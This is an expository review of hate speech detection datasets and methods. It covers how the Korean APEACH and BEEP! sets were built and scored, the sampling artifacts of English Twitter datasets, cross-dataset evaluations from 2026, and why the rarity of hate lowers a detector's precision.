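Junbum Lee, another of BEEP!'s three authors, later used APEACH for its original purpose by including it in a Korean version of a widely used program for testing language models. The program's entry in the Ecosyste.ms software catalogue, *ko-lm-evaluation-harness*, describes tests in which a model is given 0 to 50 labelled examples in its prompt and then classifies new sentences without fine-tuning. In the sample results, the score with no examples is 0.338, the same as the macro F1 of a model that labels all 3,770 sentences hateful.

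In *KIT-19*, Jang, Byun and colleagues (2024) turned the APEACH test set into training material. They converted it and 18 other Korean datasets into instructions with model answers, which developers use to train general language models to follow requests. For APEACH, the instruction is to decide whether a text contains offensive content, and the answer states whether it is hate speech. The researchers wanted Korean material written by people, as APEACH was, because translated hate speech loses its cultural background and commercial chatbots refused to write any.

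*KIT-19* does not show that APEACH makes a good training set for detection, because none of the six benchmarks Jang and colleagues used to test their models was about hate speech. The benchmarks covered skills such as reasoning and judging sentence similarity. The paper also describes APEACH's sentences as "online comments", although paid workers wrote them from topic prompts. Anyone relying on that description would think the models had learned from real abuse. Jang and colleagues also report taking 5,000 examples from each dataset, but APEACH has only 3,770, so they must have repeated some or used fewer than they reported.

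APEACH has not changed how most Korean researchers build hate speech datasets. Nearly all the other datasets of hateful or offensive text that Cho and colleagues list consist mainly of collected comments. Yu and colleagues did not include APEACH among the five Korean datasets they chose to train detectors for political comments from 2024, probably in part because it was meant for testing and is small. K-HATERS has about fifty times as many examples.

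APEACH's protection against overlap with pretraining corpora has also weakened. Its sentences have been public for about four years, and *KIT-19* distributes some of them with the correct answers, so a Korean language model trained today may well have part of the test in its training data. Developers who want an uncontaminated test would have to commission new sentences, which would cost less than a thousand dollars in wages at APEACH's rates.

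## How detectors and language models scored on APEACH and on BEEP!

To compare the two datasets, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned seven Korean language models on BEEP!'s 7,896 training comments and scored each resulting detector on both BEEP! and APEACH. Because all seven detectors learned from the same labelled comments, the differences between them come mainly from the language models, which vary in size, design and pretraining corpus.

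BEEP! has three labels for hatefulness and APEACH has two, so the researchers merged BEEP!'s "hate" and "offensive" labels into one class. They used the BEEP! validation set, 471 labelled comments that developers normally use to try out versions of a detector, because Moon and colleagues had withheld the labels of the 974 test comments to keep an online competition fair. About 66 per cent of the validation comments are hateful or offensive, compared with 58 per cent in BEEP! as a whole.

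### Seven models and their scores

KoBERT is a BERT-type model, and DistilKoBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate it. KoELECTRA is trained to spot words that a second network has swapped into a text. Its pretraining corpus includes the Modu Corpus, a government collection that contains transcribed speech and web documents as well as formal writing. KcBERT was trained only on news comments. SoongsilBERT was trained on those comments, the Modu Corpus and posts from a university forum.

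The table gives F1 on a scale of 100.

| Model | Pretraining corpus | BEEP! | APEACH | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KcBERT-Large | News comments | 82.95 | 81.16 | −1.79 |
| SoongsilBERT-Base | News comments, university forum, Modu Corpus | 82.61 | 84.24 | +1.63 |
| SoongsilBERT-Small | Same as SoongsilBERT-Base | 81.49 | 82.28 | +0.79 |
| KcBERT-Base | News comments | 80.88 | 80.86 | −0.02 |
| KoBERT | Korean Wikipedia | 80.30 | 78.85 | −1.45 |
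| KoELECTRA-V3 | Wikipedia, NamuWiki (an open encyclopedia), news articles, Modu Corpus | 79.20 | 81.01 | +1.81 |
| DistilKoBERT | Same as KoBERT | 75.70 | 77.15 | +1.45 |

The detectors averaged 80.4 on BEEP! and 80.8 on APEACH. Detectors usually do worse on a dataset they were not trained on, but these were trained on comments about celebrities and did just as well on sentences about disability, eating habits and people's home regions. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that the two datasets largely agree on what counts as hateful.

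The sentences in APEACH may also be easier to classify. Its writers were paid the same for an obvious sentence as for a subtle one, and the feedback check may have removed some hard cases. An easier test could hide a loss in performance from the change of domain. Measuring that loss would require comparing these detectors with others trained on part of APEACH and tested on the rest.

The order of the models changes little between BEEP! and APEACH. In 17 of the 21 possible pairs, the same model scores higher on both datasets. The other four pairs all include KcBERT-Large or KoELECTRA, and the researchers base their argument mostly on those two models.

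### Which F1?

Yang and colleagues do not say whether their scores are F1 for the hateful class or macro F1. The choice matters because the two test sets contain different shares of hateful text. A program that answers "hateful" every time has these scores:

| | BEEP! | APEACH |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for the hateful class | 79.5 | 67.5 |
| Macro F1 | 39.8 | 33.8 |

If the published scores are F1 for the hateful class, KoELECTRA and DistilKoBERT did worse on BEEP! than a program that ignores the comment's text. That is possible but would be odd for two models fine-tuned on nearly 8,000 comments from the same source, so the scores seem more likely to be macro F1.

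The same uncertainty affects the comparison of averages. A detector that correctly classified 81 per cent of hateful texts and 81 per cent of harmless ones in both datasets would have an F1 for the hateful class of 84.9 on BEEP! and 81.3 on APEACH. Its macro F1 would be 79.6 on BEEP! and 81.0 on APEACH. Equal scores on the two datasets would therefore mean better performance on APEACH if they were F1 for the hateful class, but slightly worse performance on APEACH if they were macro F1.

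### The argument about news comments

The researchers' main claim is that BEEP! gives an unfair advantage to language models pretrained on news comments. Their argument has four steps.

1. BEEP! consists of news comments, so it resembles KcBERT's pretraining corpus more than KoELECTRA's.
2. This resemblance raises KcBERT's score on BEEP! without making it better at recognising hate speech elsewhere.
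3. Workers wrote APEACH from scratch and in whatever style they liked, so no model has a comparable advantage on it.
4. KcBERT's lead should therefore shrink on APEACH. KcBERT-Large leads KoELECTRA by 3.75 points on BEEP! and by 0.15 on APEACH, where it also falls behind both SoongsilBERT models.

They conclude that APEACH is the fairer test of language models and that its results should generalise better.

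Other Korean models provide some support for the second step. In *KoRean based ELECTRA (KR-ELECTRA)*, the Computational Linguistics Lab at Seoul National University describes a model with the same basic design as KoELECTRA but with news comments and product reviews in its pretraining corpus. It scored 74.5 on BEEP!'s validation set with the three original labels, against 67.6 for KoELECTRA. The two were about equal at finding names in text, and KoELECTRA was better at recognising paraphrases, so KR-ELECTRA is not simply the better model. But the lab adjusted the fine-tuning settings only for its own model and used KoELECTRA's published scores, so some of the seven-point lead on BEEP! may come from that adjustment.

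Pretraining on text other than news comments may also help. SK Planet's *Dialog KoELECTRA*, a small model pretrained partly on dialogue, scored 68.3 on BEEP!, five points more than the ordinary small KoELECTRA. The two models scored about the same on formal text. Exposure to informal Korean in general could explain much of the gain on BEEP!.

That weakens the second half of step two. A model that knows slang and abbreviations has an advantage in moderating any chat, forum or comment section. Its lead on BEEP! would be misleading only to the extent that it came from something specific to news comments, such as running jokes about particular people.

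### Measuring how similar the texts are

To test the first and third steps, Yang and colleagues measured how closely each test set resembled two of the pretraining corpora, KcBERT's and SoongsilBERT's. They used TF-IDF, which stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It represents a text as a list of numbers, one for each word in a dictionary. In its simplest form:

weight of a word in a text = times it occurs in the text × ln(N ÷ n)

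Here N is the number of texts in the whole collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text has a weight of zero, while a rare word has a high weight. Cosine similarity then compares the lists a and b of two texts:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 0 if the texts have no weighted word in common and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions. Take a collection of three texts:

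- A: "Northporters park badly"
- B: "Northporters cook badly"
- C: "Ministers lie badly"

"Badly" occurs in all three, so its weight is ln(3 ÷ 3) = 0. "Northporters" occurs in two and has a weight of ln(3 ÷ 2) = 0.41. Every other word occurs once and has a weight of ln 3 = 1.10. "Northporters" is the only word with a weight above 0 that A and B share, so their similarity is 0.41² ÷ (0.41² + 1.10²) = 0.12. A and C share only "badly", so their similarity is 0.

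The researchers randomly sampled 1 per cent of each pretraining corpus and averaged the similarity between the sampled texts and those in each test set. They divided the four averages by the largest. The two corpora differed a lot in their similarity to BEEP! but less in their similarity to APEACH. Yang and colleagues took this as evidence that APEACH is less sensitive to the text a model is pretrained on.

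This evidence is thin because it covers only two corpora, and SoongsilBERT's contains every type of text in KcBERT's plus others. The comparison is therefore between news comments and a mixture that includes news comments. KoELECTRA's corpus was not measured, even though the argument depends on the gap between KcBERT and KoELECTRA. Dividing by the largest average also removes the absolute values, so a pair with a relative score of 1 could still be only slightly similar.

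Splitting text into words at the spaces causes a further problem in Korean, which attaches particles to nouns to mark their role in the sentence and endings to verbs to mark politeness, among other things. In a sample sentence in SKTBrain's *KoBERT* documentation, the language model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into units, separates the noun "model" from the particle that marks it as an object. A program that splits only at spaces would treat "model" as a subject and "model" as an object as two unrelated words. A polite APEACH sentence and a blunt comment could use the same nouns and verbs and still have a similarity near zero. The measure therefore mixes differences in vocabulary with differences in grammar and tone.

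The similarities also do not predict the scores. KcBERT-Base scores 1.73 points lower on BEEP! than SoongsilBERT-Base, even though BEEP! is closer to KcBERT's corpus of pure news comments than to SoongsilBERT's mixed corpus. SoongsilBERT's corpus also contains the news comments, and the other texts in it apparently did not lower its score.

### Did KcBERT read the test comments?

Pretraining text can also contain the same comments as a test set. A 1 per cent sample of the pretraining text is nearly useless for detecting this, because any particular test comment in the corpus would have a 1 in 100 chance of being in the sample. *KcBERT Pre-Training Corpus (Korean News Comments)* lists about 86 million texts, so a 1 per cent sample would hold about 860,000.

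It is unclear whether the corpus could contain any BEEP! comments. Yang and colleagues describe it as comments on Naver's politics news, which would exclude them. But ecosyste.ms' *KcBERT* entry, which reproduces the developer's own description, mentions no limit to politics, only comments and replies on the most-commented news articles from 1 January 2019 to 15 June 2020. BEEP!'s collection period ended in February 2020, so the two periods overlap by 14 months. KcBERT's developer, Junbum Lee, was also one of BEEP!'s three authors, though that does not show that he reused the comments.

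Anyone could check whether KcBERT's corpus contains the 471 comments, because both are public. Exact matches would make it more plausible that KcBERT had an advantage, but would not prove it. The corpus has no hate speech labels, so training on a test comment would expose the model to its wording but not its label.

Overlap has probably become more common in newer models. The pretraining data of *Polyglot-Ko*, a later family of Korean language models, includes KcBERT's comments and a "Korean hate speech dataset". The latter may well be BEEP!, which Korean developers usually list under almost that name. The problem is worse for APEACH, because Jang and colleagues turned its sentences into training examples with answers.

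### Are the gaps larger than chance?

At an accuracy of about 81 per cent, the margin of error is 3.5 points either way on BEEP!'s 471 comments and 1.3 points on APEACH's 3,770 sentences. The margins for F1 are similar. Every change in the score table is under two points, so BEEP!'s margin of error alone could account for any one of them.

Comparing margins is a crude way to judge the gap between two models because both classified the same comments. A comment that both models misclassify doesn't help show which is better. A paired test, such as McNemar's, counts only the comments that exactly one model classified correctly, and calculates how often chance would split them so unevenly between the two models.

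If we treat the scores as accuracies, a gap of 3.75 points is about 18 of the 471 comments. If KcBERT-Large alone was right on 39 comments and KoELECTRA alone on 21, the probability of a split at least that uneven between two equally good models would be about 3 per cent. If the counts were 59 and 41, the gap would be the same but the probability would be about 9 per cent. We can't tell from the published scores which case is closer to the truth. Anyone with both models' answers could run a paired test in a few minutes.

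A paired test accounts only for chance in the choice of comments. Fine-tuning also involves chance, because the added output layer starts with random numbers and the program shuffles the training examples. Two runs of the same model can differ by a point or more on a small test set, and Yang and colleagues report a single score for each model.

Some evidence suggests that the models' ranking on BEEP! is unstable. With two of the dataset's three labels merged, KoBERT scores 1.1 points higher than KoELECTRA. With all three original labels, the model page *SoongsilBERT base beep* lists KoELECTRA ahead by 1.4 points on the same validation set. Merging the labels may have helped KoBERT, or the difference may be noise. Either way, KoELECTRA's low score on BEEP! is a weak basis for a general conclusion.

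Scores on a validation set can also be too high if developers use that set to choose their settings. In *BERT-Based Logits Ensemble Model for Gender Bias and Hate Speech Detection*, Yun, Kang and Kim combined several models and chose the weights that worked best on BEEP!'s 471 validation comments. With the three original labels, two of their combinations scored 74 on those comments but 60 and 65 on the hidden test set. Yang and colleagues used the same settings for all seven models, so such a large distortion is unlikely in their results. But they trained each model for ten passes through the data, and if they kept whichever pass did best on BEEP!, the BEEP! scores would be slightly inflated relative to the APEACH scores.

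### Model size and the Wikipedia models

KcBERT-Large is about three times the size of KcBERT-Base, and KoELECTRA is a base-sized model. Comparing KcBERT-Large with KoELECTRA therefore mixes the effect of the pretraining corpus with that of size. KcBERT-Base, the better match, scores 1.68 points higher than KoELECTRA on BEEP!, or about eight comments, and 0.15 points lower on APEACH. The gap still shifts between the datasets in the direction the researchers argue, but by half as much as it does with KcBERT-Large.

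KcBERT-Large and KcBERT-Base share a pretraining corpus, so a difference in corpus cannot explain why the large model's lead shrinks from 2.07 points on BEEP! to 0.30 on APEACH. Yet this lead shrinks by about as much as KcBERT-Base's lead over KoELECTRA. The larger model may have memorized more of the comments it was trained on, which would fit the argument about overlap, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

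KoBERT contradicts the argument more directly. Yang and colleagues say its developers pretrained it on Wikipedia, the only source listed in SKTBrain's documentation. SK Telecom, the company behind the model, also mentions news sources. None of these descriptions includes comments, so pretraining should not have given KoBERT an advantage on BEEP! that it would lose on APEACH. Yet it scored 1.45 points lower on APEACH than on BEEP!, a drop nearly as large as KcBERT-Large's. DistilKoBERT, which was distilled from KoBERT, scored 1.45 points higher on APEACH.

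SoongsilBERT-Base's lead on APEACH is the strongest result in the table. It scored 3.08 points higher than KcBERT-Large and 3.38 higher than KcBERT-Base. Each gap amounts to more than 100 sentences, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of sentences. Something in SoongsilBERT's wider corpus or slightly different design helped it on APEACH.

Yang and colleagues prefer breadth as the explanation, but APEACH may also be biased toward certain models. SoongsilBERT's training data included posts from a university forum, and among APEACH's topics it scored best on education. APEACH and SoongsilBERT also both came out of Soongsil University and are hosted on the same GitHub account. None of this suggests that anyone favoured the model on purpose, but a new set of written sentences, collected by people with no model of their own in the comparison, would be a better test.

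### Scores by topic

The researchers broke down SoongsilBERT-Base's score on APEACH by topic.

| Topic | F1 |
|---|---|
| Education or field of study | 90.4 |
| Age, social status or experience | 87.0 |
| Illness or disability | 85.3 |
| Nationality or ethnicity | 85.2 |
| Race | 85.1 |
| Place of origin or residence | 83.9 |
| Eating habits | 81.8 |
| Appearance | 81.1 |
| Gender stereotypes | 79.9 |
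| Sexual orientation or identity | 76.1 |

If the ten topics are equal in size, each has about 377 sentences, and its score has a margin of error of roughly four points. The order in the middle of the table therefore means little, but the difference between the top and the bottom is too large to be due to chance.

The two lowest scores are for the topics that BEEP! covers best. If the range of topics in the training data mattered most, a detector trained on comments full of gender bias should score well on gender. Yang and colleagues had no firm explanation but suggested that people wrote about gender and sexuality in a different style in APEACH than in the celebrity comments.

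Alternatively, the detector may have treated words for women as a sign of prejudice, as one early BEEP! detector seems to have done. In BEEP!, 94 per cent of the comments with gender bias are also hateful or offensive, so the detector might flag the harmless sentences that APEACH's workers wrote about women or gay people. Precision and recall for each topic would help distinguish these explanations, since missed prejudice lowers recall and false alarms lower precision.

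### Prejudice in polite language

To support the style explanation, Yang and colleagues give four hateful sentences about gender and sexuality. Two read like abusive web comments, and SoongsilBERT-Base recognised both as hateful. One swears about someone's clothes and asks whether he is gay, and the other insinuates that female celebrities sell sex.

The detector missed the other two, which are polite. One is the claim that women have a natural duty to children and housework. In the other, a man objects to something and is told that men should put up with discomfort for everyone else's sake.

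The failure is plausible because the detector learned mostly from heavily downvoted comments, where rude wording and prejudice tend to occur together. A detector that relies on rude wording will do well on such comments but miss prejudice that is politely worded. Still, the researchers selected these examples by hand, and four sentences cannot show how often a detector misses polite prejudice. Measuring that would require labeling all of APEACH's hateful sentences by tone and comparing recall on the polite ones with recall on the rest.

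Some of these misses may also come from the labels. BEEP!'s annotators answered separate questions about bias and hatefulness, and its guidelines give the opinion that a wife must obey her husband as an example of gender bias. An annotator could mark such a comment as biased but neither hateful nor offensive. About 2.7 per cent of BEEP! comments are labelled this way. Yang and colleagues trained their detectors only on the answers about hatefulness, so a detector could miss a polite stereotype by correctly following its training labels. However, BEEP!'s "offensive" label covers implicit attacks and unethical opinions, and many annotators would have applied it to both polite sentences.

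A small experiment could help explain why the detector missed polite sentences. Researchers could fine-tune the same model again, counting a BEEP! comment as hateful if it was labeled for either bias or hatefulness. If the new detector caught many more of the polite sentences, the original definition was a large part of the problem. If it still missed them, the comments probably contained too little polite prejudice to learn from.

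### Training on written sentences

Yang and colleagues trained these detectors only on BEEP!, because they considered APEACH just large enough for testing. They believe that the same method could also produce training sets. One could train detectors on APEACH's crowd-written sentences and test them on BEEP!'s comments, but if they scored lower than detectors trained on BEEP!, that alone would not show that the difference in domain was the cause.

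APEACH is less than half the size of BEEP!'s training set, and detectors generally improve with more examples. Every APEACH sentence is about one of ten topics, nearly all of them connected with identity or social position, whereas BEEP!'s labels also cover plain insults. By Moon and colleagues' figures, 46 per cent of the hateful or offensive comments in BEEP! contain no social bias. Training on APEACH would therefore give a detector few examples of plain insults, such as mockery of a singer's voice.

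Further tests could separate these effects. Training on a random 3,770 BEEP! comments would show how much of any loss comes from having fewer examples. Removing insults without social bias from BEEP!'s training and test comments would then bring the two datasets' definitions of hate speech closer together. The remaining gap between detectors trained on comments and those trained on crowd-written sentences would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of domain, provided the test set were much larger than 471 comments.

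## English tweets found by keyword, and tweets drawn at random

BEEP! used downvotes to find hostile comments. Twitter displayed no downvotes, so researchers who collected English tweets mostly searched for words common in abuse. They needed a filter because abuse is rare. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) estimates that it makes up between 0.1 and 3 per cent of tweets, depending on the type. If 0.7 per cent of tweets are hateful, annotators have to read about 143,000 random tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. If a search raises the share to a third, they have to read 3,000.

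The search terms also affect what the hateful tweets are about and who wrote them, so a detector can learn to recognise those topics and authors instead of hate speech.

### Seventeen search terms

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, first searched manually for slurs and for terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. They noted which words and hashtags kept appearing in hateful tweets and chose 17 search terms. These included "feminazi", "islam terrorism", "victim card" and the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest whose female contestants attracted sexist remarks.

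"Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?" describes 136,052 tweets retrieved over two months, of which 16,914 were labelled: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. Almost a third of the labelled tweets were hateful. An outside annotator reviewed the labels.

Waseem and Hovy also wanted harmless uses of the same words, and they found some, such as a tweet arguing against a ban on Muslims entering a country. But if most of the tweets that contain a search term are hateful, the dataset can still have an artifact that leads a detector to treat the term as a sign of hate.

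The labelling rules added to the problem. One of the eleven criteria counted support for hashtags such as #BanIslam as offensive, so certain strings of characters were signs of hate by definition. Waseem and Hovy also noticed a sampling effect. The letter sequence "kat" was among those their detector associated most strongly with sexism, apparently from the name of a contestant on the cooking show.

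### Football as a sign of sexism

By 2019 this had become the most frequently used dataset for detecting abusive language, according to Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*. They examined which words predicted its labels, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log₂(share of abusive tweets among those with the word ÷ share of abusive tweets in the dataset)

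A word equally common in abusive and harmless tweets has a PMI of 0. About 35 per cent of the tweets in their copy of the dataset were abusive, so a word found only in abusive tweets would have a PMI of log₂(1 ÷ 0.35) = 1.5. The ten highest-ranked words included "commentator", "football", "announcer", "sport" and "driver", because many of the sexist tweets were about whether women should commentate on football. In Founta and colleagues' tweets, the top ten were all insults, slurs or swear words.

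Wiegand and colleagues then trained a simple word-based detector on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. The detector flagged 70 per cent of the tweets, but at most 5 per cent of the 500 were abusive, so no more than about 1 in 14 of the flagged tweets was abusive.

They also removed words from the dataset and repeated the usual test, in which the training and test tweets both come from it.

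| Words removed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 80.5 |
| The 17 search terms | 76.3 |
| 25 topic words, such as "football" | 74.7 |

The 25 topic words make up about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary, so a loss of nearly six points is large. The full effect of topic is at least this large, because Wiegand and colleagues chose these words from only the 100 most predictive. But the detector still scored far above chance without the 25 words, so it had either learned something about sexism and racism or found other shortcuts.

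Other datasets had similar problems. In one collection from several websites, almost 80 per cent of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "Hollywood" was among the words most predictive of abuse. In a set of Facebook posts, common Arabic first names were strongly associated with abuse.

### Racism from a single account

Nine users wrote the 1,972 racist tweets. Wiegand and colleagues found that, in their copy of the dataset, one account wrote 99 per cent of the racist tweets and two accounts wrote more than 70 per cent of the sexist ones.

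A detector can exploit this without seeing account names, because it can learn an author's favourite subjects and phrases. When researchers split the tweets at random into training and test sets, the same account's tweets end up in both, so recognising that person raises the detector's score. Two research groups gave their detectors information about the authors and reported good results, but both tested only on this dataset. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, by Arango, Pérez and Poblete, found that the near-perfect scores of leading detectors held only within particular datasets.

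Limiting the number of texts per author would prevent this. APEACH, for example, allowed each worker at most 40 sentences. The same limit would leave only about 60 racist tweets in this dataset. The dataset therefore contains a lot of evidence about how one person expressed hostility to Islam, but very little about racism on Twitter in general.

### Random tweets with a boost

Boosted random sampling is a compromise between keyword search and random sampling. Founta and colleagues collected 32 million tweets, everything that Twitter's free 1 per cent stream supplied over eleven days in 2017. They removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets, then drew about 70,000 of the rest at random. They added about 10,000 tweets that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms and that a sentiment program rated as strongly negative. About 4 per cent of the random tweets were abusive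 or hateful, compared with nearly half of the added ones.

This method favours particular topics less than a keyword search does, but it favours open abuse. A politely worded insult to women contains no listed word, so it can enter the dataset only through the random sample.

Wiegand and colleagues compared three boosted random samples with three datasets built by what they call biased sampling, in which the creators chose the topics. They merged all labels into "abusive" and "not abusive" and trained the same type of detector on each dataset. In the table, "Explicit" is the share of abusive posts containing at least one word from a list of abusive terms. The last column gives each detector's macro F1 on Founta and colleagues' tweets, which are the closest of the six datasets to a random sample of Twitter.

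| Training data | Sampling | Posts | Explicit (%) | F1 on own data | F1 on boosted tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Boosted random | 312,737 | 76.9 | 88.2 | 85.8 |
| Tweets (2018) | Boosted random | 59,357 | 75.9 | 87.3 | – |
| Mixed sources (2010) | Boosted random | 1,525 | 64.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| Mixed sources (2012) | Biased | 3,438 | 51.3 | 71.8 | 55.7 |
| Tweets (2016) | Biased | 16,165 | 44.4 | 80.5 | 60.9 |
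| Facebook posts | Biased | 15,000 | 32.7 | 70.4 | 65.9 |

Waseem and Hovy's tweets from 2016 come from the same site as the test tweets, yet a detector trained on them scored 12 points lower than one trained on a tenth as many posts from mixed sources. How the researchers chose the posts evidently mattered more here than whether they came from the same platform.

Part of this difference is due to the type of abuse in the test tweets. Three-quarters of the abusive tweets contain a listed word, which suits detectors trained on open abuse. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, where open abuse is less common, all five detectors trained on other datasets scored poorly, between 59 and 65.

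### The same comparison within one source

The six datasets differ in source as well as in sampling. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) removed the difference in source by applying both sampling methods to the same text. They drew samples of 20,000 comments from each of two large labelled sets, one from Wikipedia and one from the commenting platform Civil Comments. For each set, they drew some samples at random and others by searching for words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism".

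| F1 for the abusive class | Random samples | Topic samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Topic sampling lowered the score by 14 points in one source and 5 in the other, while changing the source lowered it by 23 to 32 points. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. But their topic samples were much milder than Waseem and Hovy's. Razo and Kübler used general words for sensitive subjects, whereas Waseem and Hovy took their search terms from tweets they knew to be hateful and ended up with a few extremely prolific authors in their dataset.

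Razo and Kübler also question the measure of explicit abuse. They asked three native speakers to check a base list of 551 supposedly abusive words from earlier work by Wiegand and colleagues. The list included "aloof" and "gossip", and the speakers disagreed with 269 of its entries. The percentages of explicit abuse are therefore rough, although the gap between 77 and 33 per cent is probably too wide to be entirely due to error.

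### Correcting for the boost

A boosted sample contains too much abuse, but researchers can correct for this if they know how they selected each tweet. *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019) describes such a correction. The researchers drew 500 tweets from those that automatic filters had marked as probably abusive and 500 from the remainder. They then gave each tweet a weight:

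weight = share of its group among all tweets ÷ share of its group in the sample

Suppose the filters mark 2 per cent of all tweets (an invented figure), but marked tweets make up half the sample. Each marked tweet then gets a weight of 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04, and every other tweet gets a weight of 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96. With these weights, researchers can estimate how common abuse is on the whole site, or how precise a detector would be there, while reading far more abuse than a random sample would contain.

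Weighting cannot correct a pure keyword sample, because hateful tweets that contain none of the 17 terms had no chance of being selected.

### Cross-dataset tests from 2026

Recent cross-dataset tests often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike average precision, AUC does not depend on the share of hateful texts in the test set.

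In *XLIST-HATE*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on three English datasets: HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab), Measuring Hate Speech (the largest of the three), and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They tested each detector on its own dataset and on four others, including the constructed sentences of HateCheck. These are the results for BERT, a small model from 2018, and Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters.

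| Training data | BERT, own data | BERT, other data | Gemma 3, own data | Gemma 3, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.915 | 0.864 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.913 | 0.889 |
| Stormfront | 0.845 | 0.665 | 0.950 | 0.862 |

BERT's score dropped by 0.13 to 0.18 on other datasets, and Gemma's dropped by 0.02 to 0.09. Larger models usually lost less, but a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that lost almost nothing when trained on Measuring Hate Speech fell from 0.924 to 0.658 when trained on HateXplain.

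These losses also depend on how hard each test set is. Girón and colleagues tried a second method, in which a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text (whether it targets a protected group, for example, or contains a slur) and a small decision tree uses the answers to classify it. With the Mistral model and a tree trained on HateXplain, this method scored 0.830 on HateXplain and 0.901 on the other datasets. Unfamiliar text is unlikely to help a detector, so the other test sets are probably easier, or their labels more consistent. If a detector trained on those datasets scored lower on HateXplain, the drop would likewise combine the effects of domain and difficulty.

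Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, trained and tested detectors on different styles of hate speech instead of different datasets. On one set of tweets, a BERT detector trained on implicit abuse caught only 44 per cent of explicit abuse, though 98 per cent of what it flagged was abusive. When trained on explicit abuse, BERT caught all the implicit abuse, but only 14 per cent of what it flagged was abusive. A program that flags everything would score the same way, whereas a detector that relied on slurs should have missed most implicit abuse. The second result may therefore have more to do with the make-up of the training and test sets than with style.

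### How much adaptation recovers

If a detector does badly on a new dataset, its developers can train it further on text from that dataset. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan measured how much this helps in *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026). They used Davidson and colleagues' tweets, HateXplain, and HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants. They trained BERT on one dataset and moved it to another, which gives six possible transfers. For the extra training, they compared labels from people, from BERT itself, and from LLaMA 3, a prompted language model with 8 billion parameters.

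| Extra training on the new dataset | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.672 |
| BERT's own confident guesses | 0.647 |
| LLaMA's confident labels | 0.861 |
| 2,000 human labels | 0.891 |
| LLaMA's or BERT's labels plus up to 2,000 human labels (best version) | 0.914 |

The exact share of the loss that adaptation recovered depends on how well BERT would have done if trained on the new dataset from the start. But no AUC can exceed 1, so the average loss was at most 1 − 0.672 = 0.328. The best version recovered 0.242, or at least 74 per cent of the loss, and LLaMA's labels alone recovered at least 58 per cent. Shubeli and colleagues picked the best version for each transfer after seeing the test scores, which slightly inflates the 74 per cent. With a single method throughout, it would be about 71 per cent.

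A further test on HatEval shows that some of this recovery was superficial. For the main results, Shubeli and colleagues split HatEval's official training data into new training and test parts, and the best adapted detectors scored 0.871 and 0.865. On HatEval's official test set, the adapted detectors they tried scored 0.657 and 0.683, well below the 0.763 that LLaMA scored with no extra training. Certain hashtags and terms accompany hate at different rates in the official training and test sets. The adapted detectors had probably learned to associate particular hashtags with hate from the training data, much as Wiegand and colleagues' detector had learned to associate football with abuse.

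The choice of Davidson tweets may also inflate the results. To get two classes, Shubeli and colleagues left out offensive tweets that no annotator had called hateful. This removed many of the cases that are hardest for detectors, and LLaMA's AUC on the remaining tweets was 0.945.

### One day of tweets

Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay without search terms. They started with nearly every tweet from a 24-hour period beginning on 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and removed the retweets. They drew 20,000 of the remaining tweets at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral.

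On average, 0.7 per cent of the randomly drawn tweets were hateful, and the share ranged from 0.2 per cent in Kenya to 1.7 per cent in India. The annotators made 720,000 judgements to find roughly 1,700 hateful tweets, or more than 400 judgements for each one. Because random samples require so much labelling, they are practical for testing detectors but hardly for training them.

The HateDay paper tests publicly available detectors, Perspective API and two prompted language models on three kinds of text. Average precision was 87.2 per cent on HateCheck, 40 per cent on a sample of existing academic datasets and 9.4 per cent on HateDay.

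### Why rarity lowers precision

Rarity lowers average precision just as it lowers F1, so detectors would score lower on HateDay even if its tweets were exactly like those in the academic datasets. For a single threshold,

precision = (h × r) ÷ (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of texts that are hateful, r is recall, and f is the share of harmless texts that the detector wrongly flags. Take a detector with a recall of 90 per cent that wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless texts, and run it on two sets of 100,000 texts.

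| | Half hateful | 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts | 50,000 | 700 |
| Hateful texts flagged | 45,000 | 630 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 2,500 | 4,965 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 11.3% |

The detector distinguishes the two classes equally well in both sets. Its precision falls sharply in the second because that set contains 142 harmless texts for every hateful one.

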